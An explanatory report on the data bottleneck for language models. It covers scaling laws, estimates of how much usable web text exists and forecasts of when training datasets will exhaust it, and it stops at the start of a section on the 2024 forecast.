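# Can new data sources relieve the data bottleneck for language models? Scarcity, price and the supply of training text

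## What a data bottleneck is and why language models might meet one

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. During training, it processes an enormous body of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Making one takes computation ("compute"), training methods and text. Developers can buy more chips, and researchers keep finding better methods, but the supply of good human writing grows slowly whatever the AI industry does. A data bottleneck occurs when a developer has enough compute to train on more good text than it can get, so the shortage of text limits its next model.

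In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) say that the compute used for the main stage of training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 per cent. How much this gap matters depends on how much more text a larger compute budget can put to good use. Most of the debate relies on a single formula to answer that question, and explaining the formula requires defining a few terms first.

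### Tokens and the stages of training

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts a token at about 0.8 English words, so a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 125,000 tokens. The count for a given text depends on the program that splits it. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives 12.5 trillion tokens of training text by the developer's own method, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion by any of the other methods it compares. Comparisons between published token counts could be off by a similar margin.

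Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training comes later and uses demonstrations, human ratings or graded tasks to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then a short intermediate stage of about 100 billion tokens, then reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on graded attempts at tasks. Worries about "running out of data" mostly concern pretraining because it uses the most data.

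An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. A developer who runs four epochs over a trillion tokens trains on four trillion tokens but has only one trillion tokens of text. The formula below comes from training runs that used each token at most once.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

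L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2.0, that probability is typically about 14 per cent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

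- **E** is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- **A/N^a** is the penalty for having a model of finite size.
- **B/D^b** is the penalty for having trained on a finite sample of text.

Each penalty shrinks as its own input grows, with diminishing returns. In this formula a larger model does nothing to reduce the data penalty.

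Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against text. The best split is the point at which one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more tokens, or a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The fitted exponents a and b are close to each other, so the two sides stay equal only if N and D grow at about the same pace. Each then rises roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute allows about twice the parameters and twice the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put this "compute-optimal" split at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

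That was a large change of practice. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text, and most of the biggest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0.

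If compute grows fourfold a year and developers follow the square-root rule, the amount of text they need doubles every year, while the web grows by 3 per cent. According to the 2022 estimates, a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion.

Many developers want even more text than that because they overtrain, which means using more data per parameter than is compute-optimal to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers do this deliberately. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 1,900 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, at a given compute budget, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square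 root of five).

The 2022 constants were wrong, though the rule of thumb survived. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper had made matters worse. Their corrected version is:

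L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants had implied about 70. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, however, the refit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the figure of 20 holds up even if the 2022 paper misstated its model sizes by as much as 15 per cent. Their check reuses the same training runs, so it adds no evidence about much larger ones.

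### A worked example: text stops growing and models do not

Suppose a developer has 300 billion tokens and can never get more. The data penalty is 2085.43 divided by (300 billion)^0.3658, or 2085.43 / 15,790, which is about 0.132. At 20 tokens per parameter, the right model has 15 billion parameters and a size penalty of 0.139. The loss is 1.817 + 0.139 + 0.132, which comes to 2.089 when the unrounded terms are added. If compute grows, this developer can only enlarge the model, while a rival with unlimited text raises both N and D.

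| Compute | Parameters, text capped at 300 billion tokens | Loss | Parameters and tokens, text unlimited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 billion | 2.089 | 15 billion; 300 billion | 2.089 |
| 10× | 150 billion | 2.012 | 47 billion; 950 billion | 1.997 |
| 100× | 1.5 trillion | 1.977 | 150 billion; 3 trillion | 1.937 |
| 1,000× | 15 trillion | 1.962 | 470 billion; 9.5 trillion | 1.896 |
| No limit | infinite | 1.949 | infinite; infinite | 1.817 |

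The capped developer cannot get its loss below 1.949, which is E plus the data penalty. The rival reaches a lower loss with an ordinary model of 150 billion parameters.

These gaps look tiny, but the corrected formula puts Gopher at 2.000 and Chinchilla at 1.974, and that difference of 0.026 went with 7.6 points on the exam questions. The table also shows that, under the formula, progress continues after the text runs out, but the capped developer falls further behind as compute grows. With ten times the compute, the capped developer gets 84 per cent of the rival's improvement; with a thousand times, it gets 66 per cent.

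The table's exact figures are open to serious doubt. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show that the formula is least accurate where model size and data are most out of proportion to each other, with errors of several per cent. The capped developer ends up in this region, and several per cent of 1.95 is as large as most of the differences above. The overall pattern is more reliable. The replacement formula in *Skaling* lets size and data interact, and it still leaves a floor when D is fixed and N goes to infinity.

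Kim and colleagues estimated the floor experimentally, using only 200 million tokens of web text. Under standard settings, larger models eventually got worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. This number can't be compared with those above because the data and scale differ. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. The floor therefore depends partly on the training method, and a better method can make up for some of the missing text.

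*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) classifies training runs as compute-bound, data-bound or model-bound, according to which resource limits the result. A developer with a capped supply of data starts out compute-bound and gradually becomes data-bound.

### nostalgebraist's argument

In a 2022 post titled "chinchilla's wild implications", the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used the original constants to illustrate the idea that "we might be 'running out of data'", as Besiroglu and colleagues recount. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) took the post's claim that data would soon limit scaling as the starting point for its projections.

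With the constants published in 2022, Gopher's loss includes a penalty of 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited data. Making Gopher infinitely large would therefore remove at most 0.05 of loss, while more text could remove up to 0.25. Developers had been competing on parameter counts, which reached 530 billion in the largest model of the day, and so were working on the smaller of the two problems. Once they began to add more data, they would need more text with every increase in compute, and the supply of good text is finite.

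The corrected constants weaken part of this argument. Gopher's data penalty falls to 0.13, still well over twice its size penalty. For Chinchilla, the old constants gave 0.16 for data and 0.08 for size, which implied that even a well-proportioned model had too little text. The new ones give 0.075 and 0.081, which is close to balance. So data mattered more than size for the 2021 models that had too little data for their size, but not in general. The long-run claim is more secure because it depends only on the form of the formula. If D stops growing and N does not, the data penalty eventually accounts for nearly all the loss that training could still remove. Scaling laws can't predict when that will happen, because it depends on how much usable text exists.

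### Quantity, quality and coverage

D counts tokens, and the formula treats every token as a draw from the same pool. Real shortages are more particular. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates three things a developer might lack:

- **Data quantity** is more of the same, such as further articles like those in Wikipedia.
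- **Data quality** is better examples of skills the dataset already shows, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Data coverage** is data on skills not yet represented. Forethought's examples include operating machines in a factory, and the steps of building a financial model in a spreadsheet where the existing data holds only finished spreadsheets.

Quantity is the only property of the data that appears directly in the scaling law. Quality changes the law's constants, but there is no standard measure of it, so Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. The law does not account for coverage. Loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training text, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss on web pages and still contain no information about work that people rarely write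 down.

This is why one kind of data can be scarce while another is plentiful. Forethought points out that code is abundant, while there is much less data showing good judgement about which research to pursue. Another trillion tokens of web text would do little to fill that gap. A few thousand expert demonstrations might help a good deal, though they would hardly change the pretraining total. Forethought also judges that a limited supply of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques, including reinforcement learning, made up the difference and kept up the overall pace. If that is right, someone who tracks only how capable the models are could miss a real bottleneck in the quantity of data.

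In most markets a shortage raises the price, and the higher price brings out more supply. Text might work the same way, since a developer with idle compute should be willing to pay more for good tokens as they grow scarce. Hiring people to write looks hopeless as a way to get large quantities of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the largest open archive of web pages holds, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. But a great deal of text already exists outside the public web, and small amounts of expert work may be worth far more per token than web pages. Does scarcity raise the value of text enough to bring in new sources, and do those sources supply the kind of data that is short?

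## How to estimate how much usable text exists

How soon a shortage of text starts to limit language models depends on how much text exists, which nobody can count directly. A good starting point is the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made in 2022 and rebuilt in 2024. In its summary of the 2024 version, Epoch AI puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Reproducing the figure takes only simple arithmetic and shows which inputs matter.

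### From web pages to tokens

The calculation starts from the indexed web, which is the set of pages that a search engine has stored and can return as results. It multiplies three numbers:

raw stock = pages in the index × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds roughly one letter or space of English text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contained 250 billion pages. To estimate how much text each page held, they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit organisation. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and they used 7,000 as their estimate. A token takes up about four bytes.

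250 billion × 7,000 × 0.25 = 438 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion. It differs from the figure above because Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range, drew values at random from the ranges many times, and took the median of the results. Some ranges aren't centred on the single value used above. For example, a token takes between two and five bytes, and the geometric mean of that range is about 3.2. Using 3.2 bytes per token gives nearly 550 trillion. These differences are small compared with the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

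Nearly all of that spread comes from the page count:

| Input | Central value | 95 per cent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 87% |
| Bytes of text per page | 7,000 | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 12% |

The last column compares the squared logarithms of the ratios beside it, under the assumption that the three errors are independent. A forecaster who wants a tighter estimate should therefore refine only the page count.

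### Where the page count comes from

Google rarely discloses the size of its index, so researchers infer it from search results. The method, from van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder's *Estimating search engine index size variability* (2016), uses a reference collection of web pages whose full contents are known. Suppose the word "are" appears on half of the collection's 500,000 pages. If a search engine reports one million results for "are", its index should hold about two million pages. In an example on the website *daily estimated size of the World Wide Web*, 14.1 billion results for "the" imply an index of 23.6 billion pages.

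An estimate from a single word could be misleading, so van den Bosch and colleagues averaged the results from 28 words, from very common ones such as "and" to rare ones such as "reticular". The method works when the reference collection resembles the collection being measured. When they tested it on collections of known size, the error was 1.3 per cent for web pages from the same source as the reference collection and 3.6 per cent for Wikipedia, but the method overestimated an archive of *New York Times* articles by 126 per cent.

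The method also needs the search engine to report accurate counts, and these have been unreliable. Search engines often read only part of their list of matching pages and estimate the rest. Van den Bosch and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index daily for almost nine years, and their results ranged from under 2 billion pages to 49.4 billion. Over one six-week period, the estimate rose from 1.96 billion to 45.7 billion. Of the 24 changes that Google announced to its systems, 20 coincided with a jump in the estimates. They concluded that one-off estimates of the size of the web deserve little trust.

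The figure of 250 billion pages is a one-off estimate. Villalobos and colleagues took match counts for 100 words from Google's API, which reports about twice as many matches as the ordinary search page. Counts from the search page would have given about 125 billion pages and halved the estimate of the raw stock.

Testimony from the American antitrust trial of Google provides a rough outside check. In The Capitol Forum's transcript, *USA v Google* (2023), a government lawyer asked Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, whether the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," Nayak replied, and he agreed that the number had fallen for a time. At 1,750 tokens a page (7,000 × 0.25), 400 billion documents would hold 700 trillion tokens, well inside the published interval. The evidence is thin, since the figure came from the lawyer and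 Nayak didn't confirm it, but it does suggest that the estimate of 250 billion documents is not ten times too high or too low.

Some published page counts are much larger. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016) reported that Google knew of 130 trillion pages, up from 30 trillion in 2013, though it had not indexed them all. At 1,750 tokens each, these pages would hold over 70 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues think internet users have ever uploaded, so most of them can't be ordinary human writing. Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google's Search Index Size?* quotes Nayak's explanation that the web contains a lot of spam and that Google wants an index of the useful parts. The size of the index therefore depends on Google's choices and storage costs as well as on how much people write.

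### A ceiling and a floor

Villalobos and colleagues checked the index method against an estimate based on the number of internet users. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year and summed the results. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, or about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate.

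That figure is an upper limit for the indexed web, because it includes text behind logins. It is also calculated as if the average user had always written the same amount, and without subtracting pages that have disappeared, although estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2 to 16 per cent. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on Google's result counts.

Common Crawl gives a lower bound of 130 trillion tokens (interval 100 to 260 trillion). The archive has about 75 billion distinct web addresses, which at 1,750 tokens each gives 131 trillion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, and a likely total of more than 100 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent only if most of the 300 billion pages are repeat visits to the same addresses, so multiplying 300 billion by 1,750 would give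 four times too much text.

### From raw text to the effective stock

Much of the raw text is useless for training, and developers can use the useful part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues adjusted their estimate for each of these facts.

They judged that developers can train on between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text (text with repeated passages removed) without much loss of performance. The range is based on two experiments from 2023. Penedo and colleagues removed around 30 per cent of their text at the filtering stage when they built the web dataset RefinedWeb. Marion and colleagues first cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its original size by ordinary cleaning. They got their best model by then discarding half of the remaining text, which left 10 per cent of the original.

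The researchers multiplied their estimate by 3 to 5 to account for training on the same text more than once. The experiments they relied on indicated a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, but the researchers lowered the upper limit because a 15-fold gain would take far more epochs than developers normally run.

The middle of the first range, in proportional terms, is 20 per cent, and the middle of the second is about 3.9:

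510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The paper's headline figure is 300 trillion, and 400 trillion appears only as the size of the stock when training sets catch up with it, around 2028. Growth explains most of the difference. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year, and at 5 per cent 300 trillion becomes 365 trillion after four years, which rounds to 400. Multiplying the middle values also gives 400 trillion for 2024, so the choice between the two numbers is mostly a matter of rounding. No conclusion should depend on that choice, because the interval runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

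A more serious mistake is to treat the effective stock as an amount of distinct text. The adjustments for quality and repetition together multiply the raw stock by between 0.3 and 2, so they nearly cancel and the effective stock looks much like the raw one. But only about 20 per cent of the raw 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, is distinct and usable. A developer with 15 trillion distinct good tokens therefore has about 15 per cent of what exists, though its dataset is only 5 per cent of the 300 trillion effective stock. Comparing a dataset with the 300 trillion is valid only if the dataset's size also includes repeats.

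### Why the 2022 estimate was thirty times lower

Two years earlier, the same group, Villalobos and colleagues, had estimated the stock of "high-quality" text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that it would run out before 2026. That estimate covered only English and counted low-quality text separately. According to Epoch AI, they modelled the high-quality stock as roughly half scraped web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The supply of curated sources therefore limits the size of the whole stock.

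Models trained on carefully filtered and deduplicated web text can outperform models trained on curated collections. People had reasonably expected a model to learn more from an edited book than from a web page, and developers had built their datasets accordingly. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues tested web text by assembling five trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone, and their models outperformed those trained on curated collections. The same year, Xie and colleagues worked with the Pile, which combines web pages with curated sources, and improved their models substantially by raising the web share to between 40 and 70 per cent.

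If well-filtered web pages are as good as books, the stock of good text is no longer limited by the number of books. Epoch AI attributes a fivefold increase in its estimate to this finding, and a further two- to fivefold increase to repeating text in training. Together, these raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion, which is most of the way to the new headline estimate.

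These experiments measured overall performance, so they are good evidence about quality but weaker evidence about coverage. A model can do better on average with web text and still lack something found only in specialist books.

### How much of the web is usable

A recent experiment suggests that the range of 10 to 40 per cent depends on how short of text the developer is. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares several cleaning methods by running each on the same 17.69 billion tokens of English Common Crawl text and training models on what it kept. The scores below are average accuracy on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 1.

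| Cleaning method | Tokens kept | Score of a small model (400 million parameters) | Score of a larger model (2.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.133 | 0.280 |
| C4 rules | 29% | 0.137 | 0.241 |
| FineWeb rules | 29% | 0.147 | 0.279 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 40% | 0.126 | 0.301 |
| ReScraper | 42% | 0.153 | 0.318 |
| UltraX | 61% | 0.139 | 0.306 |
| DataOrchestra | 77% | 0.146 | 0.307 |

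C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are well-known web datasets that use hand-written rules to drop bad pages. The last three methods use language models to edit pages or decide which ones to keep.

The small model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, so it needed little repetition whichever cleaning method was used, and FineWeb's strict rules helped it. The larger model trained on 55.9 billion tokens and had to repeat the text that survived FineWeb's rules about 11 times. At that size, the strict rules did no better than no cleaning at all, while DataOrchestra kept more than twice as much text as they did and performed clearly better. Strict filtering helps when text is plentiful but loses its advantage when text is scarce, so the usable share should rise as developers run short. The two adjustments in the 2024 estimate are therefore linked, since a developer that keeps more text needs to repeat it less.

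Better tools also raise the share. Yu and colleagues used a language model to classify the pages that the rules dropped, and it marked 31 to 65 per cent of them as worth keeping, depending on the rule. The 77 per cent figure still isn't safe to use in a forecast, because DataOrchestra and ReScraper both rewrite some pages, which makes part of their output machine-written, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters is very small by commercial standards.

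Other filters point towards the bottom of the range. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, applied a demanding quality filter to an entire crawl. On a typical site that Common Crawl had fetched almost completely, 4 per cent of pages passed.

Ostendorff also estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of good pages at addresses the crawler already knew. Sampling three pages from each site and then concentrating on the best sites collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as visiting every site equally. But smarter crawling would add little to the total, because even 100 million more pages at 1,750 tokens each would add 175 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl.

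### What open datasets confirm

Datasets that anyone can download offer a partial test of the estimate, because their makers have actually collected the text.

| Dataset | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 1.3 billion |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia articles | 4.3 billion |
| C4 | Cleaned Common Crawl pages | 156 billion |
| RefinedWeb | Filtered Common Crawl pages | 600 billion public, 5 trillion in all |
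| Common Corpus | Uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text in many languages | 2 trillion |
| Common Pile | Public-domain or openly licensed text | About 2 trillion (8 terabytes at 4 bytes per token) |
| RedPajama, version 2 | Web pages | 30 trillion |

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) gives the sizes of the older collections, and *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the size of Common Corpus. *Under the Influence* also reports that Common Corpus needed further cleaning before use, partly to remove scanning errors, so even an openly licensed collection shrinks when it is filtered.

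If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are usable, it should yield 13 to 52 trillion. RedPajama's 30 trillion is near the middle of that range, which supports this part of the estimate. The step from Common Crawl to the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens has no such support, because nobody outside Google can download and inspect the pages that are in Google's index but not in Common Crawl.

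Adding up the sizes of open datasets would overstate the supply of text, because many of them process the same pages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) traces C4, RefinedWeb and the multilingual collection OSCAR to Common Crawl. HPLT 3.0, a very large European collection from 2025, also draws on Common Crawl, along with the Internet Archive. A new dataset built this way may be cleaner than earlier ones but contain no new writing.

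Books, PDFs and code need to be estimated separately because the index method counts every document as an average web page. In samples that Villalobos and colleagues measured, the average book had about 587,000 characters, the average scientific paper 47,000 and the average code file 5,200. Counting a paper as a 7,000-byte page therefore misses most of its text. This has only a modest effect on the total, since the average length would rise by about 6 per cent if one in every hundred documents in Google's index were as long as a scientific paper. At roughly 136,000 tokens each, ten million books contain about 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 100 trillion tokens of usable web text, so their value has to come from quality and coverage.

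Epoch AI has not changed its estimate much since. Its *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, puts the stock at between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens.

### What the count leaves out or gets wrong

**Machine-written text** is the source of error most likely to grow. Villalobos and colleagues excluded it when they counted internet users' writing, but the index method has no step that removes it, so a chatbot-written page that Google indexes counts as human text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is between 9 and 25 per cent of what Villalobos and colleagues estimate people upload. (*AI in 2030* gives the figure as 100 billion tokens a day, which would be 36 trillion a year.) Presumably most of this output went into private conversations and much less reached the public web.

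Machine-written text hardly affects the estimate of the 2024 total. Even if machines wrote a fifth of indexed text, the correction would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, whose upper bound is 16 times its lower bound. Machine-written text matters more for estimates of growth. If the indexed web grows by 5 per cent a year and machines write all of the increase, the stock of human text isn't growing. Old crawls are useful here because pages that Common Crawl saved before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contain far less machine-written text.

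Text in languages other than English could raise the estimate. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one observatory of online languages put the English share of the web at 20 per cent in 2023. If the observatory is right and Common Crawl misses much of the non-English text, the true total is 2.25 times as large. It is hard to say how much of the extra text is usable, because the standard quality filters were trained on English examples. Ostendorff found that one popular filter gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005, while another scored the English sites higher.

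The index overstates how much text AI developers can use because it includes pages that search engines may read but developers may not, such as those on sites that block AI crawlers.

**Private text** is the largest omission. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same. These figures are very rough. For the platforms, they divided each one's text by its share of web traffic and got totals from 140 trillion tokens (starting from Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (starting from Facebook). For messages, they assumed 100 billion a day on Meta's apps, averaging 5.66 words, which they converted to 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words is about 7 tokens, so their yearly total of 165 trillion should be nearer 260 trillion. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year if one message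 in ten is original.

Private writing could raise the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of it. Training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and it is split among competing companies, so no single developer could train on all of it.

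**Pictures and video** aren't included in a count of text, but they are often suggested as a way around its limits. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, which makes the world's images worth 300 trillion tokens and its video 1,350 trillion. *AI in 2030* suggests that images and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more. Both figures depend on how many tokens of text an image or a second of video is worth, which nobody has established. If only the speech in a video is useful, a second is worth at most five tokens, and the estimate for video falls to 225 trillion.

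## How to date the point at which training uses up the text

To turn an estimate of the stock into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast training datasets will grow. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues defined exhaustion as the point at which a single training run uses as many tokens as there are in the effective stock, which is adjusted for quality and repetition. They combined two forecasts of demand, one based on past dataset sizes and one on computing power, and got a median date of 2028.

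### Extrapolating past growth

Villalobos and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The line rises by 0.38 powers of ten a year, so datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.0). The researchers started their projection at about 10 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed datasets of early 2024, which were 12 trillion tokens for Databricks' DBRX and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.

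If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens and grows by 5 per cent a year, demand catches up with it after t years, where

10 × 2.4^t = 300 × 1.05^t

t = ln(30) / (ln 2.4 − ln 1.05) = 3.40 / 0.827 ≈ 4.1 years

Counting from the start of 2024, that gives early 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input changed | Date of exhaustion |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2028 |
| Effective stock of 100 trillion tokens | Late 2026 |
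| Effective stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | Mid-2029 |
| Datasets grow 1.9 times a year | Late 2029 |
| Datasets grow 3.0 times a year | Early 2027 |
| Largest dataset in 2024 was 15 trillion tokens | Mid-2027 |

Doubling the stock of text delays the date by only about ten months, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves it by less than three years. Forecasters can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even a stock of 3,000 trillion tokens, including private messages and closed platforms, would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half.

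On a later page that tracks dataset sizes, Epoch AI puts their growth at 3.7 times a year, which would bring exhaustion forward to late 2026. That rate depends on which models and years the regression includes, and the early models in the database are tiny research projects.

The date also depends on how tokens are counted. According to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes the database, dataset size counts each token once, however often the model sees it. That count should be compared with the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, not the effective stock, and the trend line then reaches the limit in late 2026. But many of the published figures count all the tokens seen in training, including repeats. For example, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of 36 trillion tokens, and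 the three stages of training add up to about the same number. So 2028 is probably closer to what the data support, although the database mixes the two kinds of count.

### Deriving demand from computing power

The other forecast starts from compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, so the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, becomes C = 6D²/20, or

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore need 408 trillion tokens, about the size of the effective stock in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest run to reach that scale that year.

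Newer figures also give a date of mid-2028. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The formula gives 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Reaching 5 × 10^28 operations takes another hundredfold increase, or 2.9 years of fivefold growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because growth in compute drove the growth in datasets. Fivefold growth in compute implies that datasets grow by a factor of √5, or 2.2, a year, close to the trend line's 2.4.

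The main reason for a second forecast is that growth in compute may slow. In the 2024 paper, the two projections agree until about 2030, after which limits on money, chips and electricity slow the compute-based one. Two trends point to an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest run grew only that fast after Grok 4, it wouldn't reach 5 × 10^28 operations until the middle of 2030. That is a late estimate, because a developer can outpace chip sales for a while by giving one run a larger share of its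 chips.

### Combining the forecasts, and overtraining

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. For each dataset size, they averaged the two projections' probabilities that the true figure is smaller. This keeps the full spread of both, whereas averaging only the central forecasts would have hidden the difference between them. The resulting median date is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The equal weights are a judgement, but they have little effect before 2030 because the projections hardly differ until then.

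All of this assumes compute-optimal training. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much text, which is a little under one year of growth at 2.4 times a year, so it moves exhaustion from 2028 to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

The fivefold figure comes from a simple model of a developer's profits. It assumes that customers buy more when the product is better and less when it is more expensive, and that a small overtrained language model costs less to run. If customers respond only weakly to price, the most profitable amount of training is close to compute-optimal. If a price rise of one per cent cuts sales by two per cent, it is about fivefold overtraining, and it approaches a hundredfold if customers are even more responsive. Villalobos and colleagues chose these responses to illustrate the range and did not measure them, so the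 2027 date is best treated as a scenario.

Once training has used up the available text, developers could still enlarge their models while holding text at 300 trillion tokens. By the 2024 paper's calculation, this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold of further balanced scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress could then continue, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years.

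### The 2022 forecast got demand right and supply wrong

In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text in early 2024 according to their compute-based projection (90 per cent interval 2023.2 to 2025.3) and in mid-2024 according to their historical projection (2023.5 to 2025.7).

Training datasets passed the estimated stock of 10 trillion tokens almost exactly when predicted, with DBRX in March 2024 and Llama 3 in April, but the text did not run out. A year later, Alibaba trained a model on 36 trillion tokens. The estimate of demand was very accurate, but better filtering and repeated use of the same text had made the estimate of the stock far too low.

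The forecasters had anticipated this. They called their assumption of no major innovation in data efficiency unrealistic, and they listed "learned metrics to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources" among the likely ways to avoid a shortage. Their median exhaustion date was 2024, but they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20 per cent. Readers who remember only the date will think the forecast was further off than it was. What counts as "high-quality text" depends on what developers can use with current methods, and it can change within a year or two.

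### The 2024 forecast so far

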